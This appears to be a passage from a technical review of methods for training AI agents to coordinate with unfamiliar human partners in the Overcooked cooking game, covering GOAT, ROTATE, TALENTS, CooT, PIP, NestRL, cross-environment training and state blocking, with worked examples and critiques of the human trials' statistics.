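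The adversary has four layers and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 16 numbers in z. It learns by REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes a choice more likely when it leads to a high reward. Since it sets z once per game and gets no information about the kitchen, it can't make a partner stop cooking when the other player misses a signal. The decoder could produce that behaviour only if it had already learned it, and the maximum entropy partners weren't rewarded for failing with unfamiliar players.

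Suppose the decoder can produce only three partners, with these scores:

| Partner | With its own copy | With the cooperator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the cooperator's score picks C, the partner that does nothing, whereas one that maximises regret picks B, which can cook but works badly with this cooperator. If practice raises the cooperator's score with B to 75, B's regret falls to 5 and the regret-maximising adversary picks A instead. Practice therefore keeps shifting to the partner with the largest measured regret.

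### Tests in simulation

Chaudhary and colleagues compared GOAT with a version that used the same kind of frozen decoder but minimised the cooperator's score. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT's cooperator scored clearly higher with a human proxy. The minimising adversary settled on a region of the latent space where partners earned little, such as the one that stood still in a corner. Chaudhary and colleagues say that freezing the model ensures valid, cooperative partners, but they also acknowledge that the recordings contained poor ones. Freezing the decoder prevents the adversary from training it to produce new forms of sabotage, while the regret objective steers the search away from partners that are already useless.

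GOAT's choices of z were widely scattered at first, then concentrated in one region, and later moved to others. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the adversary moved each time the cooperator had adapted. This is plausible, but the cooperator trains only with the adversary's current choices, so the same movement could occur if the cooperator forgot old partners as it learned new ones.

In a matrix game with several separate regions of high reward, GOAT found and used all of them, while rival methods, including CoMeDi and maximum entropy training, got stuck or gave some regions the wrong weight. However, GOAT's VAE had learned from eight policies made by CoMeDi, and in a related test, a decoder trained on four such policies reproduced only those four. GOAT's advantage may therefore lie mostly in how it chose among known conventions. The game also lasts a single step, so it can't test whether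 a cooperator adapts to its partner.

In Overcooked, GOAT scored higher with the human proxy than four methods that train on simulated populations, and it improved in fewer training steps. However, it needs an extra self-play game to measure each partner's regret, so a fair comparison of training compute should count these games.

### The trial with 40 people

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific and used the same two kitchens as the GAMMA trial. Each person played six rounds in random order, one with GOAT and one with each of five other agents. As in the GAMMA trial, each agent had five trained versions, and the program picked one for each round.

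In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in the comparison, the GAMMA agent based on a maximum entropy population. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from that agent's or from that of an agent trained directly with the maximum entropy population. The table gives the p-value for GOAT against each agent.

| GOAT compared with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
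|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹ |
| FCP | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| Cloned-partner agent | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Maximum entropy | 1.0 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| GAMMA with maximum entropy | 0.349 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The comparison with GAMMA is the most informative because both agents learned from a generative model of the same kind of population and differed mainly in how the training program chose z. GOAT also used no human recordings. The trial did not include GAMMA HA, which does use them, though GAMMA HA had led the plain maximum entropy version of GAMMA by only 5% in Multi-strategy Counter.

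The smallest p-values can't be right if each person counts once. With at most 40 results per agent, a t-test would return 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹ only if the averages differed by more than a thousand standard errors. The GAMMA trial's widest gap in the same kitchen was about 19. The calculation must have treated many results from the same people as independent.

A rough check suggests that the main result would survive a stricter analysis. Forty people playing six rounds each makes 40 games per agent, or 20 per kitchen if the researchers split them evenly. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and that the GAMMA agent averages 88, as it did in the earlier trial. A 38% lead is then about 33 points, and the standard error of the difference is

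25 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 8 points

The lead would be about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, though its exact size would remain uncertain.

Participants also rated each agent on a five-point scale. Chaudhary and colleagues present these ratings as charts and base their claim of better cooperation with people on the scores.

### Has Counter Circuit reached a ceiling?

Chaudhary and colleagues call GOAT "statistically equivalent" to the two closest agents in Counter Circuit and suggest that all three play close to the best possible level. But failing to find a difference does not show that the agents are equal, because on the same rough assumptions, the trial could easily miss a difference of 10 points, or half a soup per game.

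Earlier trials also suggest higher scores were possible. In this kitchen, GAMMA HA had outscored the same two kinds of agent by 10 and 15 points, and HSP had beaten a maximum entropy agent by about one soup per game. GOAT outscored its two closest rivals in Counter Circuit when each played with the human proxy. People may still have limited the scores in the GOAT trial, for example by moving slowly, but showing this would require an estimate of the best score an agent could reach with them.

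Counter Circuit's single recipe could also explain the result. If the decoder's partners differ less there than in Multi-strategy Counter, random sampling may already give the cooperator enough practice with the difficult ones. A targeted search would then add little, even with scores well below the maximum.

### Partners that work badly with their own copies

Ideally, regret would compare the cooperator's score with the best score any agent could reach with the same partner. GOAT instead uses the partner's self-play score, which is easy to measure but can be far too low. For example, two cooks who fill pots and never serve score 0 together, while a good server could score 100 with one of them. If the cooperator scores 20 with such a cook, GOAT calculates a regret of 0 − 20 = −20, although the cooperator could gain 80 points. The adversary would therefore choose a partner that stands still,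 whose regret is 0, over this cook.

Partners that adapt can cause the same problem. The table gives average scores per round for the earlier ten-round game with two letters. One possible cooperator copies its partner's last move. The other repeats its own letter after a match and picks at random after a mismatch.

| Partner | With its own copy | Best possible | With the copying cooperator | With the repeating cooperator |
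|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Copies the last move | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

By GOAT's measure, the copying cooperator's highest regret is 0.05 and the repeating cooperator's is 0.10, each with the partner that always plays A, so the copying cooperator ranks higher under GOAT's objective. But the repeating cooperator scores 0.90 with both partners, while the copying cooperator scores only 0.50 with a partner that copies. When regret is measured against the best possible scores, the copying cooperator's highest regret is 0.45 and the repeating cooperator's is still 0.10, so the repeating cooperator ranks higher.

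This weakness probably mattered little in the trial, because the decoder had learned from agents trained in self-play, and the fully trained ones do well with copies of themselves. It would matter more with a model trained on recordings of people, who may specialise in one job or wait for their partner to take the lead.

### Training a best response for each partner

Wang, Rahman and colleagues avoid this problem by training a best response to each new teammate and using its score in place of the self-play score. Their method, ROTATE, trains the teammates directly instead of searching a frozen model, so it needs another way to prevent sabotage. Let B be the best response's score with a teammate and C the cooperator's. In a basic version of their objective, the teammate maximises

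(B − C) + λB

The weight λ rewards a teammate for being someone a suitable partner can work with. Wang, Rahman and colleagues prove that a teammate that maximises this objective satisfies

B ≥ (λ · R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

where R_max is the highest score any teammate can reach with its best response and R_min is the lowest score any teammate can produce with the current cooperator. If these are 100 and 0, λ = 1 guarantees that some partner can score at least 50 with the teammate, and λ = 3 guarantees 75. With λ = 0, which is regret alone, the guarantee is only 0.

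The guarantee applies only to games played from the start, so a teammate can satisfy it and still sabotage games with other partners. Wang, Rahman and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that shuts down for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The best response to this robot is to keep away from it, which scores well, but once the robot has shut down, nobody can finish a dish. ROTATE therefore also measures B and C from situations that arise during games with the cooperator. The shutdown then lowers B as well as C, so the teammate gains less from it.

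ROTATE was tested on the five original kitchens and a game about collecting apples, and it had the highest average score on five of these six tasks. The main tests used 9 to 13 simulated teammates per task and did not compare ROTATE with GOAT. In Counter Circuit, cooperators did best with new teammates at intermediate values of λ, which suggests that the most accommodating partners don't provide the best practice. ROTATE's extra safeguards require more training, because it trains a new teammate and a best response in every round, whereas GOAT only chooses a new z and plays a self-play game.

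### Where the search can go wrong

Even an exact measure of regret can direct practice to the wrong partners. Suppose the two-letter game lasts one round and the partner always plays A or always plays B. The cooperator has no time to find out which, so whatever it does, its expected regret is at least 0.5 with one of them. An adversary could pick B until the cooperator learned to play B, then switch to A, and so on. It would keep moving around the latent space while the cooperator made no lasting progress.

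*ROTATE* describes a similar one-step task with two objects, and *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls the general problem regret stagnation. Training concentrates on cases where regret is high but can't be reduced, and the agent stops improving on cases where it could still learn. To limit this and reduce forgetting, ROTATE trains its cooperator on an even mix of all the teammates made so far. GOAT's gain with people in Multi-strategy Counter suggests that its search found plenty of regret that training could reduce, at least in that kitchen.

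The search may also leave the part of the latent space where the decoder is reliable. GOAT limits how far z can move and adds a KL penalty for moving away from N(0, I), but the penalty is weak. Its weight is 0.1, so moving the mean of one number in z from 0 to 10 adds a penalty of 0.1 × 10²/2 = 5. If training counts regret in game points, this is a quarter of the points for delivering one soup. A random draw from N(0, I) almost never produces a number beyond 4, so the decoder has had little or no training on values near 10 and may not play like any of the agents it learned from.

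Within the reliable region, the adversary can find only behaviour that the decoder learned from the recordings. If the model were trained on CoMeDi's onion-only population, the cooperator might reach very low regret with every simulated partner and still fail with a person who picks up a tomato.

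## TALENTS and later systems: inferring the partner's strategy during play

GAMMA and GOAT use z only to create training partners and don't give it to the cooperator. Because the training program chooses z for each simulated partner, it could also supply z to the cooperator, which could then learn a response to each strategy directly. Liang and colleagues tried this with GAMMA, but they published only preliminary results and left the idea to future work. A person's z is unknown, so a cooperator trained this way has to estimate it during the game and may respond badly when the estimate is wrong.

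TALENTS (Team Adaptation via Latent No-Regret Strategies) replaces the continuous z with a short list of strategies and estimates which one the partner is following. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) first described it in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, and the full account is in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*.

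### From a latent space to a list of strategies

The method has four steps:

1. Train a VAE on a partner population's games, as in GAMMA. Here z has eight dimensions, and the decoder uses it to predict the player's next 50 actions, which are high-level ones such as picking up a plate.
2. Encode the recorded games and group the resulting points into K clusters, each of which stands for one strategy.
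3. Train the cooperator. For each game, the program picks a cluster, draws z from around its centre, lets the decoder play the partner with that z, and tells the cooperator which cluster it picked.
4. With a new partner, estimate the cluster during play and give the cooperator the estimate.

To choose K, the number of clusters, the designers computed a silhouette score for each point, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score close to 1 means that the clusters are well separated. In the Open kitchen, the best value was K = 11, and a cooperator trained with 11 clusters averaged 866 points. The average was 651 with a single cluster, which gives the cooperator no information about its partner's strategy. Four clusters gave 620 points and 16 gave 649, so adding clusters did not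 always help.

The cooperator's network produces a number for each action, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Before the softmax, TALENTS adds a learned adjustment to each number, with a different set of adjustments for each cluster of partners. Adding 1.1 to the number for washing plates, for example, triples the odds of washing plates, because e^1.1 ≈ 3. A cluster's adjustments are the same in every state of the kitchen, so they can make the agent wash plates more often with one kind of partner, but the rest of the network determines when. When TALENTS instead added the cluster to the network's input, which is the more usual approach, the resulting agents differed less from one type of partner to another and scored lower.

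### Scoring strategies by their predictions

TALENTS uses its decoder to match a new partner to the clusters. At each step, the decoder predicts the partner's next action once for each cluster, and the clusters whose predictions are more accurate gain weight. TALENTS does not run the encoder on the new partner's play because people play differently from the agents in the recordings, and an encoder can give misleading output for unfamiliar input.

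The update is a version of fixed share, an algorithm from 1998 for combining the predictions of several "experts" when the best expert may change. Let w_c be the current weight of cluster c and p_c the probability that it gave to the action the partner then took. The loss of the cluster is −log p_c, and the algorithm multiplies its weight by exp(−η · loss), which equals p_c^η. The learning rate η sets how strongly one action counts. After rescaling, the weights are

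w̃_c = w_c · p_c^η / (w₁ · p₁^η + … + w_K · p_K^η)

The algorithm then takes a fraction α of the total weight, the sharing rate, and divides it equally among the clusters:

new w_c = (1 − α) · w̃_c + α/K

Take three clusters with equal weights, η = 1 and α = 0.1.

| Cluster | Weight before | Probability of the observed action | After rescaling | After sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.663 |
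| 2 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.123 |

The cooperator uses only the cluster with the highest weight, so it then acts as if its partner belonged to cluster 1. With η = 1, the rescaling step is Bayes' rule. Sharing amounts to assuming that, before each action, the partner has a 10% chance of picking its strategy again from the list.

Sharing matters when the partner changes strategy. Suppose the probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for 20 actions. The partner then switches to the third strategy, and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Without sharing, each of the first 20 actions multiplies the ratio of cluster 1's weight to cluster 3's by seven, and each later action divides it by seven, so cluster 3 needs 21 actions after the switch to move ahead. With sharing at α = 0.1, cluster 3's weight can never fall below 0.1/3, or about 0.033. It is about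 0.039 when the partner switches, 0.22 after one more action and 0.61 after two, so cluster 3 moves ahead after two actions.

The designers tested this by replacing the simulated partner halfway through a 2,400-step game with one that had different preferences. A version of TALENTS without sharing kept its belief about the old partner and scored lower than TALENTS in the second half. The arithmetic above explains the lower score, since after 1,200 steps of evidence for one strategy, this version could need about 1,200 more, the rest of the game, to switch to another.

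Sharing also discards evidence about partners who don't change. With the settings TALENTS used (η = 0.2, α = 0.4 and losses capped at 1), the action in the table would move the weights only to 0.351, 0.325 and 0.325. Each update also removes 40% of any existing lead, so less than a tenth of it remains after five updates. The agent therefore tracks what its partner has done in the last few moments, which suits a person who changes jobs often but makes little use of habits that show up only over several minutes.

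### Scores with simulated partners

The main tests used the same kitchens and the same 12 preference-weighted partners as the earlier comparison of GAMMA with direct training. The table gives the average score of TALENTS, followed by the score of either GAMMA or a cooperator trained directly with the population, whichever was higher.

| Population | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
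| FCP | 710 / 617 | 636 / 538 | 34 / 56 | 596 / 395 |
| Maximum entropy | 721 / 682 | 641 / 575 | 37 / 50 | 568 / 369 |
| Preference-based | 842 / 574 | 643 / 513 | 57 / 79 | 648 / 640 |

TALENTS led in all nine comparisons outside Forced Coordination, though some of the leads were smaller than the variation between runs. In Forced Coordination, the directly trained cooperator won with every population. Like GAMMA, TALENTS struggles there with ineffective generated partners, and its method of choosing clusters makes this worse. Like maximum entropy training, this method favours partners with whom the cooperator scores badly, so it keeps choosing the ones who contribute least.

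Li and colleagues ranked the methods in the same order in their earlier tests, but the scores were very different. In the Ring kitchen, for example, direct training averaged only 90 points across the three populations. The order of the methods is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between their scores.

The full paper includes a preliminary comparison with E3T, a self-play method whose training partner mixes the agent's own policy with random actions. E3T also trains a module to predict what the partner will do. It averaged 549 points, against 606 for TALENTS and 374 for GAMMA, so predicting the partner may help a lot even without a generative model of partners.

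### The trial with 119 recruits

Li and colleagues recruited 119 people online and assigned each to Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination. Everyone played three four-minute games in random order, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and a cooperator trained directly with the population. Agents can act at each of the game's ten steps a second, but people manage only three or four actions a second, so the team slowed all the agents to human speed. Otherwise, a fast agent could have scored well by doing most of the work itself.

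Team scores differed significantly between the agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and TALENTS scored higher than each of the other two (p < .05). Participants also rated their partners on seven-point scales. Ratings of how smoothly the team worked (F(2,122) = 4.31, p = .02) and of trust (F(2,122) = 3.23, p = .04) differed between the agents, but on both scales TALENTS had a reported advantage only over the directly trained agent.

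Li and colleagues removed inactive players and people who failed trap questions. For a design with three agents and three groups of participants, the second number in each F statistic is 2 × (n − 3), which implies that about 86 people counted towards the scores and 64 towards the ratings. The size of the effect also follows from the F statistic:

2 × 5.76 / (2 × 5.76 + 166) ≈ 0.065

The choice of agent therefore explains about 6.5% of the variation in scores that remains after allowing for differences between people and kitchens, which is a real but modest effect. The test pools the three kitchens, so it does not show whether direct training kept its lead in Forced Coordination with human partners.

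The trial also does not show that inferring the partner's strategy caused the improvement, because TALENTS differs from GAMMA in two other ways. It draws partners from clusters and favours difficult ones, and either change could have produced a better cooperator. In a fairer test, people would play with the same trained agent with and without a correct estimate of the cluster.

### Three other answers

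CooT takes the partner's recent games as input and doesn't use a list of strategies. Wang and colleagues tested it with 36 people. PIP, from Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, is for kitchens where the agent often can't see its partner. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train an agent for partners who are adapting to it at the same time. They presented the method at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS and tested it with people in a longer paper, *NestRL* (2026).

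| System | What the agent infers | People | Result with people | Best rival in the same trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | The best response, from the last five games | 36 | 63.5 points | 53.0 (maximum entropy) |
| PIP | Where a hidden partner is and what it will do | 66 | 476.0 points | 370.4 (GOAT) |
| NestRL | How the partner will react | 25 | 79.6% of dishes delivered | 52.0% (PACE) |

The trials used different kitchens and scoring rules, so results cannot be compared across rows. PACE, an earlier system, encodes recent games into a vector and receives an extra reward for identifying its partner.

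### Keeping recent games in context

CooT is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Each of its training examples contains five recorded games between a preference-weighted partner and its best response, a separate state s from the same pairing, and the action â that the best response takes in s. Training minimises −log p(â | s, five games). Because s does not continue the recorded games, the network can't predict â by continuing a sequence and has to infer the partner's habits. With a new partner, CooT's weights stay fixed. It starts with no games in its context, adds each game as it ends and keeps only the five most recent.

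Wang and colleagues also tried adding an encoder to HSP that compresses the earlier games into a latent vector, as many systems do. HSP's average score over five kitchens fell from 56.2 to 40.2, compared with 36.0 for PACE and 68.8 for CooT. They suggest that an encoder trained to reconstruct whole games uses its capacity on details that don't matter for coordination, and that its output may mislead the agent about an unfamiliar partner. The TALENTS paper gives much the same reason for not encoding a new partner's play.

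CooT's lead with people is less certain than the table suggests. The paper reports an uncertainty of 9.5 points for CooT's average, almost as large as its 10.5-point lead. Participants rated CooT only slightly more adaptive than the maximum entropy agent (3.1 against 2.9), although 18 of the 36 chose CooT as their favourite. The trial used Coordination Ring, where CooT had shown no advantage with simulated partners (38.3 points against 41.1 for HSP). The most useful comparison is with an agent that was cloned from the same recordings but sees only the current state. It averaged only 51.0 points with people, which suggests that remembering earlier games helped CooT.

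An agent that relies on memory of whole games adapts slowly. When Wang and colleagues replaced one simulated partner with another, CooT took between one and six games to recover, whereas TALENTS updates its estimate at every step. Longer memory did not always help. In Coordination Ring, the average score rose from 33.9 points with one game in context to 41.1 with five, then fell to 36.0 with seven, probably because the oldest games no longer matched how the pair was playing.

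### When the partner is out of sight

Yang and colleagues adapted the TALENTS kitchens so that each cook sees only the seven-by-seven tiles around itself. Two different strategies can look alike to a VAE trained on one cook's limited view, because the actions that distinguish them happened outside that view. The cooperator later has to decide what to do without seeing its partner.

For the first problem, they train a "teacher" VAE that takes as input everything visible to either cook, and then a "student" that gets only one cook's view. An extra penalty, KL(q_T, q_S), keeps the student's distribution over z close to the teacher's for the same stretch of play. The student's decoder then supplies training partners, as in GAMMA.

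For the second problem, the cooperator has a separate memory that learns to predict where the partner is and will be, what it will do in the next few steps, and what it tends to do later. The simulator provides the correct answers during training, but with a new partner the cooperator has only its own view and predictions.

PIP averaged 249 points with 12 new simulated partners in the Open kitchen, while GAMMA averaged 163. Adding only the teacher raised GAMMA's score to 182, and adding only the predictions raised it to 183, so the two parts worked much better together. When Yang and colleagues blanked out the predictions in a trained agent, its score fell most with the partners it had seen least.

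But predicting a partner's next moves evidently helps even when the partner is in plain sight, so hidden partners can't be the whole explanation. When Yang and colleagues trained each system with a full view of the same kitchen, PIP scored 256, hardly more than with the small window, while GAMMA scored 143. Open is the kitchen where the cooks lose sight of each other least, so hidden partners may explain a different share of PIP's lead in the others.

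PIP's lead in the trial with 66 people is the clearest of the three trials. Each person played a two-minute game with each of PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, in random order. People and agents saw only the area around their own cook. PIP scored 34% more than GAMMA and 29% more than GOAT, and 48 people ranked it first. Yang and colleagues compared each person's results across the three agents, which avoids the inflated statistical significance of the GAMMA and GOAT trials. However, GAMMA and GOAT were designed for a full view, so Yang and colleagues had to retrain them for the limited view.

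### A partner who is also adapting

TALENTS can follow a partner who changes strategy, but its training partners don't change in response to the cooperator over the course of several games as a person might. If both players wait to see what the other does, neither starts. Biswas and colleagues avoid this by training in levels:

- Level 0 consists of fixed policies, each committed to one way of doing the task.
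- A level-1 agent trains with frozen level-0 policies and learns to adapt to them.
- The level-2 agent, which is the cooperator, trains with several frozen level-1 agents.

In the two-letter game, the level-0 agents would be "always A" and "always B", and a level-1 agent could learn to copy them. The best response to a copying partner is to pick a letter and keep to it.

Biswas and colleagues found this pattern in a kitchen with three salads, where each salad needs one ingredient from each cook. Level-1 agents committed to a salad after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of games. The level-2 agent committed before its partner in 79.6% of games, and the partner followed its choice in 84% of those games. Agents trained by older methods committed first in less than half of their games and often got stuck.

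The AAMAS paper reports a 90% success rate with eight new adaptive partners, compared with 57.5% for the best competing method. *NestRL* adds a more informative comparison by training each of several network designs with level-0 partners and, separately, with adaptive ones. Training with adaptive partners raised PACE's success rate from 56% to 83% and improved every other design too, so the training partners made much of the difference. However, the test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, with only the random seeds changed.

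Freezing each level also prevents the private signals that CoMeDi's mixed-play was meant to discourage. Agents that learned at the same time as their partners succeeded in every game with those partners but in only 19% of games with new ones. For agents trained in levels, the success rate fell by 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners.

In the trial, 25 people each played two rounds of five games with NestRL and with PACE. Teams with NestRL delivered more dishes (p = .024), and their success rate rose during a round while PACE's stayed flat. People also rated NestRL as more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56). But the improvement during a round could simply come from people learning to follow their partner, which would be easy with an agent that always starts the same salad at once. The trial did not include such an agent for comparison.

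An agent that has trained only with followers also has little reason to yield to a person who insists on a different choice. Biswas and colleagues did get more flexible behaviour from their level-2 agent when its level-1 partners could make only some of the salads. The agent picked up one ingredient and waited for a reaction. If its partner could not make the salad that needed that ingredient, the agent switched to one the partner could make in 61% of games, but only 21% of those games ended in a delivery.

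### The nearest known strategy

All four systems interpret a new partner in terms of the partners they trained with, and the fixed-share update does this even when none of them fits. Suppose the three clusters assign probabilities of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 to the partner's action instead of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Every cluster now predicts badly, but the rescaling step divides by the total, so the new weights are again 0.663, 0.213 and 0.123. The cooperator treats the partner as a member of cluster 1 just as confidently as before. TALENTS caps the loss, so the three clusters would tie, but it would still have to pick one. A designer could have the agent play cautiously when the probabilities stay low, since they would indicate an unfamiliar partner, but TALENTS has no such rule.

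The other systems have no explicit list, but their training limits them in a similar way. CooT was trained on best responses to 36 partners, and cutting the number of partners to 12 lowered its score by 24%. PIP learned its predictions from generated partners, and NestRL learned how level-1 agents react.

Li and colleagues argue that with a truly new partner, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy in training. The theorem behind this claim is about prediction. If the best description of a partner over T steps uses m strategies in turn, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that description's by at most an amount proportional to

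√(T · (m · log K + m · log(T/m)))

This grows more slowly than T, so the average excess per step shrinks as the game goes on. But the cluster that best predicts a person's actions may not be the one whose response earns the most points. For example, someone who passes tomatoes across the counter may look most like a partner who passes onions. An agent that has learned to put whatever arrives into the onion pot would then ruin the soup, even though it had found the closest match.

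## Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

The methods so far try to improve an agent's training partners or its ability to read them, but they train and test the agent in the same kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that the fixed kitchen is itself a cause of failure. An agent that always cooks in one kitchen can learn a routine such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact" without learning that onions go into pots. The routine breaks down when a new partner gets in the agent's way.

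Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent only with its own copy but keeps changing the kitchen. If Jₘ is the score in kitchen m, CEC maximises

E[Jₘ(π, π)], averaged over randomly generated kitchens m

The standard recipe does the reverse, averaging over partners while the kitchen stays the same.

McKee, Leibo and colleagues had already measured part of this effect in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021). They trained self-play agents in 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated Overcooked kitchens and tested them in 100 new ones. Agents trained in about 1,000 kitchens scored nearly as well in new kitchens as in familiar ones. When agents from different runs played together in new kitchens, the pair's score rose with the number of kitchens either agent had trained in. But in a kitchen they all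 knew, pairs did best after training in 100 or 1,000 kitchens and worse after 10,000. McKee and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

### A game with two squares

Jha and colleagues first tried CEC in a game on a five-by-five grid. Two players start on opposite sides. They lose 1 point every step and earn 3 points for each step in which they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both green squares are equally far from both players, so separate self-play runs can settle on opposite conventions. An FCP cooperator, trained with a population of partners, can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails when the squares move.

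The CEC agents trained with random starting positions and random squares, but never with the fixed version. Over 100 steps, a player that always takes the free square needs three steps to reach it and then earns 2 points a step. As a share of the maximum of 200 points, this is

(97 × 2 − 3)/200 = 0.955

CEC agents from different runs averaged 0.931 in the fixed version and 0.966 in 100 new versions. When the researchers added a pair of pink squares that earned the same reward, CEC's score in the fixed version dropped to 0.404, still above the population-trained agents (0.251) and self-play (0.083). Changing the layout therefore helped less when there were more equally good solutions.

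### A hundred million billion kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens as follows:

1. Take the walls of one of the five original kitchens and remove everything else.
2. Put an onion dispenser, a pile of dishes, a pot and a serving area in random places that a cook can reach.
3. Add further equipment of each kind on the remaining walls.
4. Place the two cooks at random, one on each side if a wall divides the kitchen.
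5. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time, and fill the space around it with walls to make a nine-by-nine grid.

The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It discards any with equipment in the same places as a test kitchen. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, which is about 12 million games if a game lasts 256 steps. Even with a new kitchen every game, an agent would see about one in ten billion of the possible kitchens, so it can't succeed by memorising kitchens.

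The agent was tested in the five original kitchens, which were not completely new to it because it had trained in kitchens with the same walls but with the equipment in other places. All the generated kitchens also use the same recipe, so this training does not prepare an agent for a partner who wants to make tomato soup.

### Who had trained in the test kitchen?

Jha and colleagues compared CEC with plain self-play, FCP and E3T, the self-play method with partly random partners. They trained these three methods separately in each of the five original kitchens, also for 3 billion steps. The comparison included no generative partner model, although Liang, Du and Jaques worked on both CEC and GAMMA.

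In inter-seed cross-play, CEC averaged 130.5 points over the five original kitchens, more than any of the other methods, even though they had the advantage of training in those kitchens. After fine-tuning with a further 100 million steps of self-play in the test kitchen, CEC scored higher still.

The advantage reversed in 100 newly generated kitchens, where FCP and E3T scored zero in all of them. Each of their agents had trained in only one kitchen, while CEC had trained on kitchens from the same generator. The zeros are good evidence that agents trained in one kitchen learn routines specific to it. They do not show that varied partners are less useful than varied kitchens, because the FCP and E3T agents had no training in other kitchens.

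Jha and colleagues also paired CEC with agents trained by the other methods, to check that the CEC runs had not all learned the same convention. CEC did about as well with these partners as population-trained agents did.

### Eighty people

The human study had 80 participants, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. They played 200-step games with the agents in random order and answered seven questions after each game. Jha and colleagues published the scores and ratings mainly as charts.

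Both versions of CEC scored higher with people than self-play and FCP did, and plain CEC's lead over FCP was significant (p < 0.001). This is a strong result because FCP had trained in the test kitchen and plain CEC had not. But E3T scored higher than either version of CEC, so the abstract's statement that CEC "outperforms competitive baselines quantitatively" does not hold for the best baseline. E3T's training in the test kitchen may explain part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because the fine-tuned CEC agent had also trained there, though for far fewer steps.

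Participants rated CEC the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable partner, and the least frustrating. Across the seven questions, they rated its fine-tuned version significantly higher than both FCP and E3T (p < 0.01). CEC also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to the person can lower the score, because the agent goes along even when the person's plan is poor.

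Participants also played with self-play and FCP agents that had trained in a different kitchen. These agents could hardly cooperate, and people rated them the most frustrating.

### How a new kitchen could teach an agent to give way

In Counter Circuit, agents from one self-play run learned to walk clockwise, with the cook at the top doing more of the work. Agents from another run learned to walk anticlockwise, with the cook at the bottom doing more. Agents from the two runs played badly together, but a CEC agent could work with either kind.

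One explanation is that a self-play agent in a fixed kitchen always knows what its copy will do, so it has little reason to watch it. A new kitchen changes the best route and which cook is better placed for each job. A fixed route no longer works, but some general habits do, such as stepping aside in a narrow passage, or fetching a dish when the other cook is already bringing the last onion. These habits don't depend on the partner being a copy, so they should also work with a person. The low number of collisions and maps of where the agents went both fit this account. The maps show CEC agents spread across the kitchen but most often near the equipment, including both pots. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has tested whether CEC agents follow these habits.

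General habits also don't settle every choice. Suppose one cook is closer to the next job in nine kitchens out of ten, and both are equally close in the tenth. Two agents from different training runs that both leave each job to the closer cook will agree in all nine kitchens and in half of the ties, or 95% of the time. In a test kitchen where every choice is a tie, they will at first agree only half the time, just like agents trained in that kitchen alone.

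*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found evidence of this problem in a foraging game with two goals, where two players score only if they both stand on the same goal. CEC agents did well when the goals moved but did worse with new partners. When both the goals and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with variety in both.

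Varying both the kitchen and the partner is difficult. When Jha and colleagues trained CEC with E3T's partly random partners, the average score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The later system, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains several self-play agents across generated kitchens. It then freezes six of them at early, middle and late stages, and trains a cooperator with these partners, again across generated kitchens. The cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate both its partner's action and how the kitchen will change. Without this prediction task, its cross-play scores were clearly lower.

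In a trial with 73 people, CECP scored significantly higher than CEC, FCP, maximum entropy training, CoMeDi and PACE. All of these except CEC had trained in the test kitchens, which gave them an advantage over CECP. This result is better evidence for varying both the kitchen and the partner than for varying the kitchen alone. CECP's designers did not compare it with GAMMA or GOAT.

### Blocking states to create new partners

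State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (May 2026), keeps the real kitchen unchanged and creates virtual versions of it. In each version, the partner loses points for coming close to a particular state of the game, which might be one in which a cook stands on a certain tile with an onion. The partner still earns points for soup, so it learns a different way to cook. Its reward is

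R′ = R − α · Σ 1/(d + ε)

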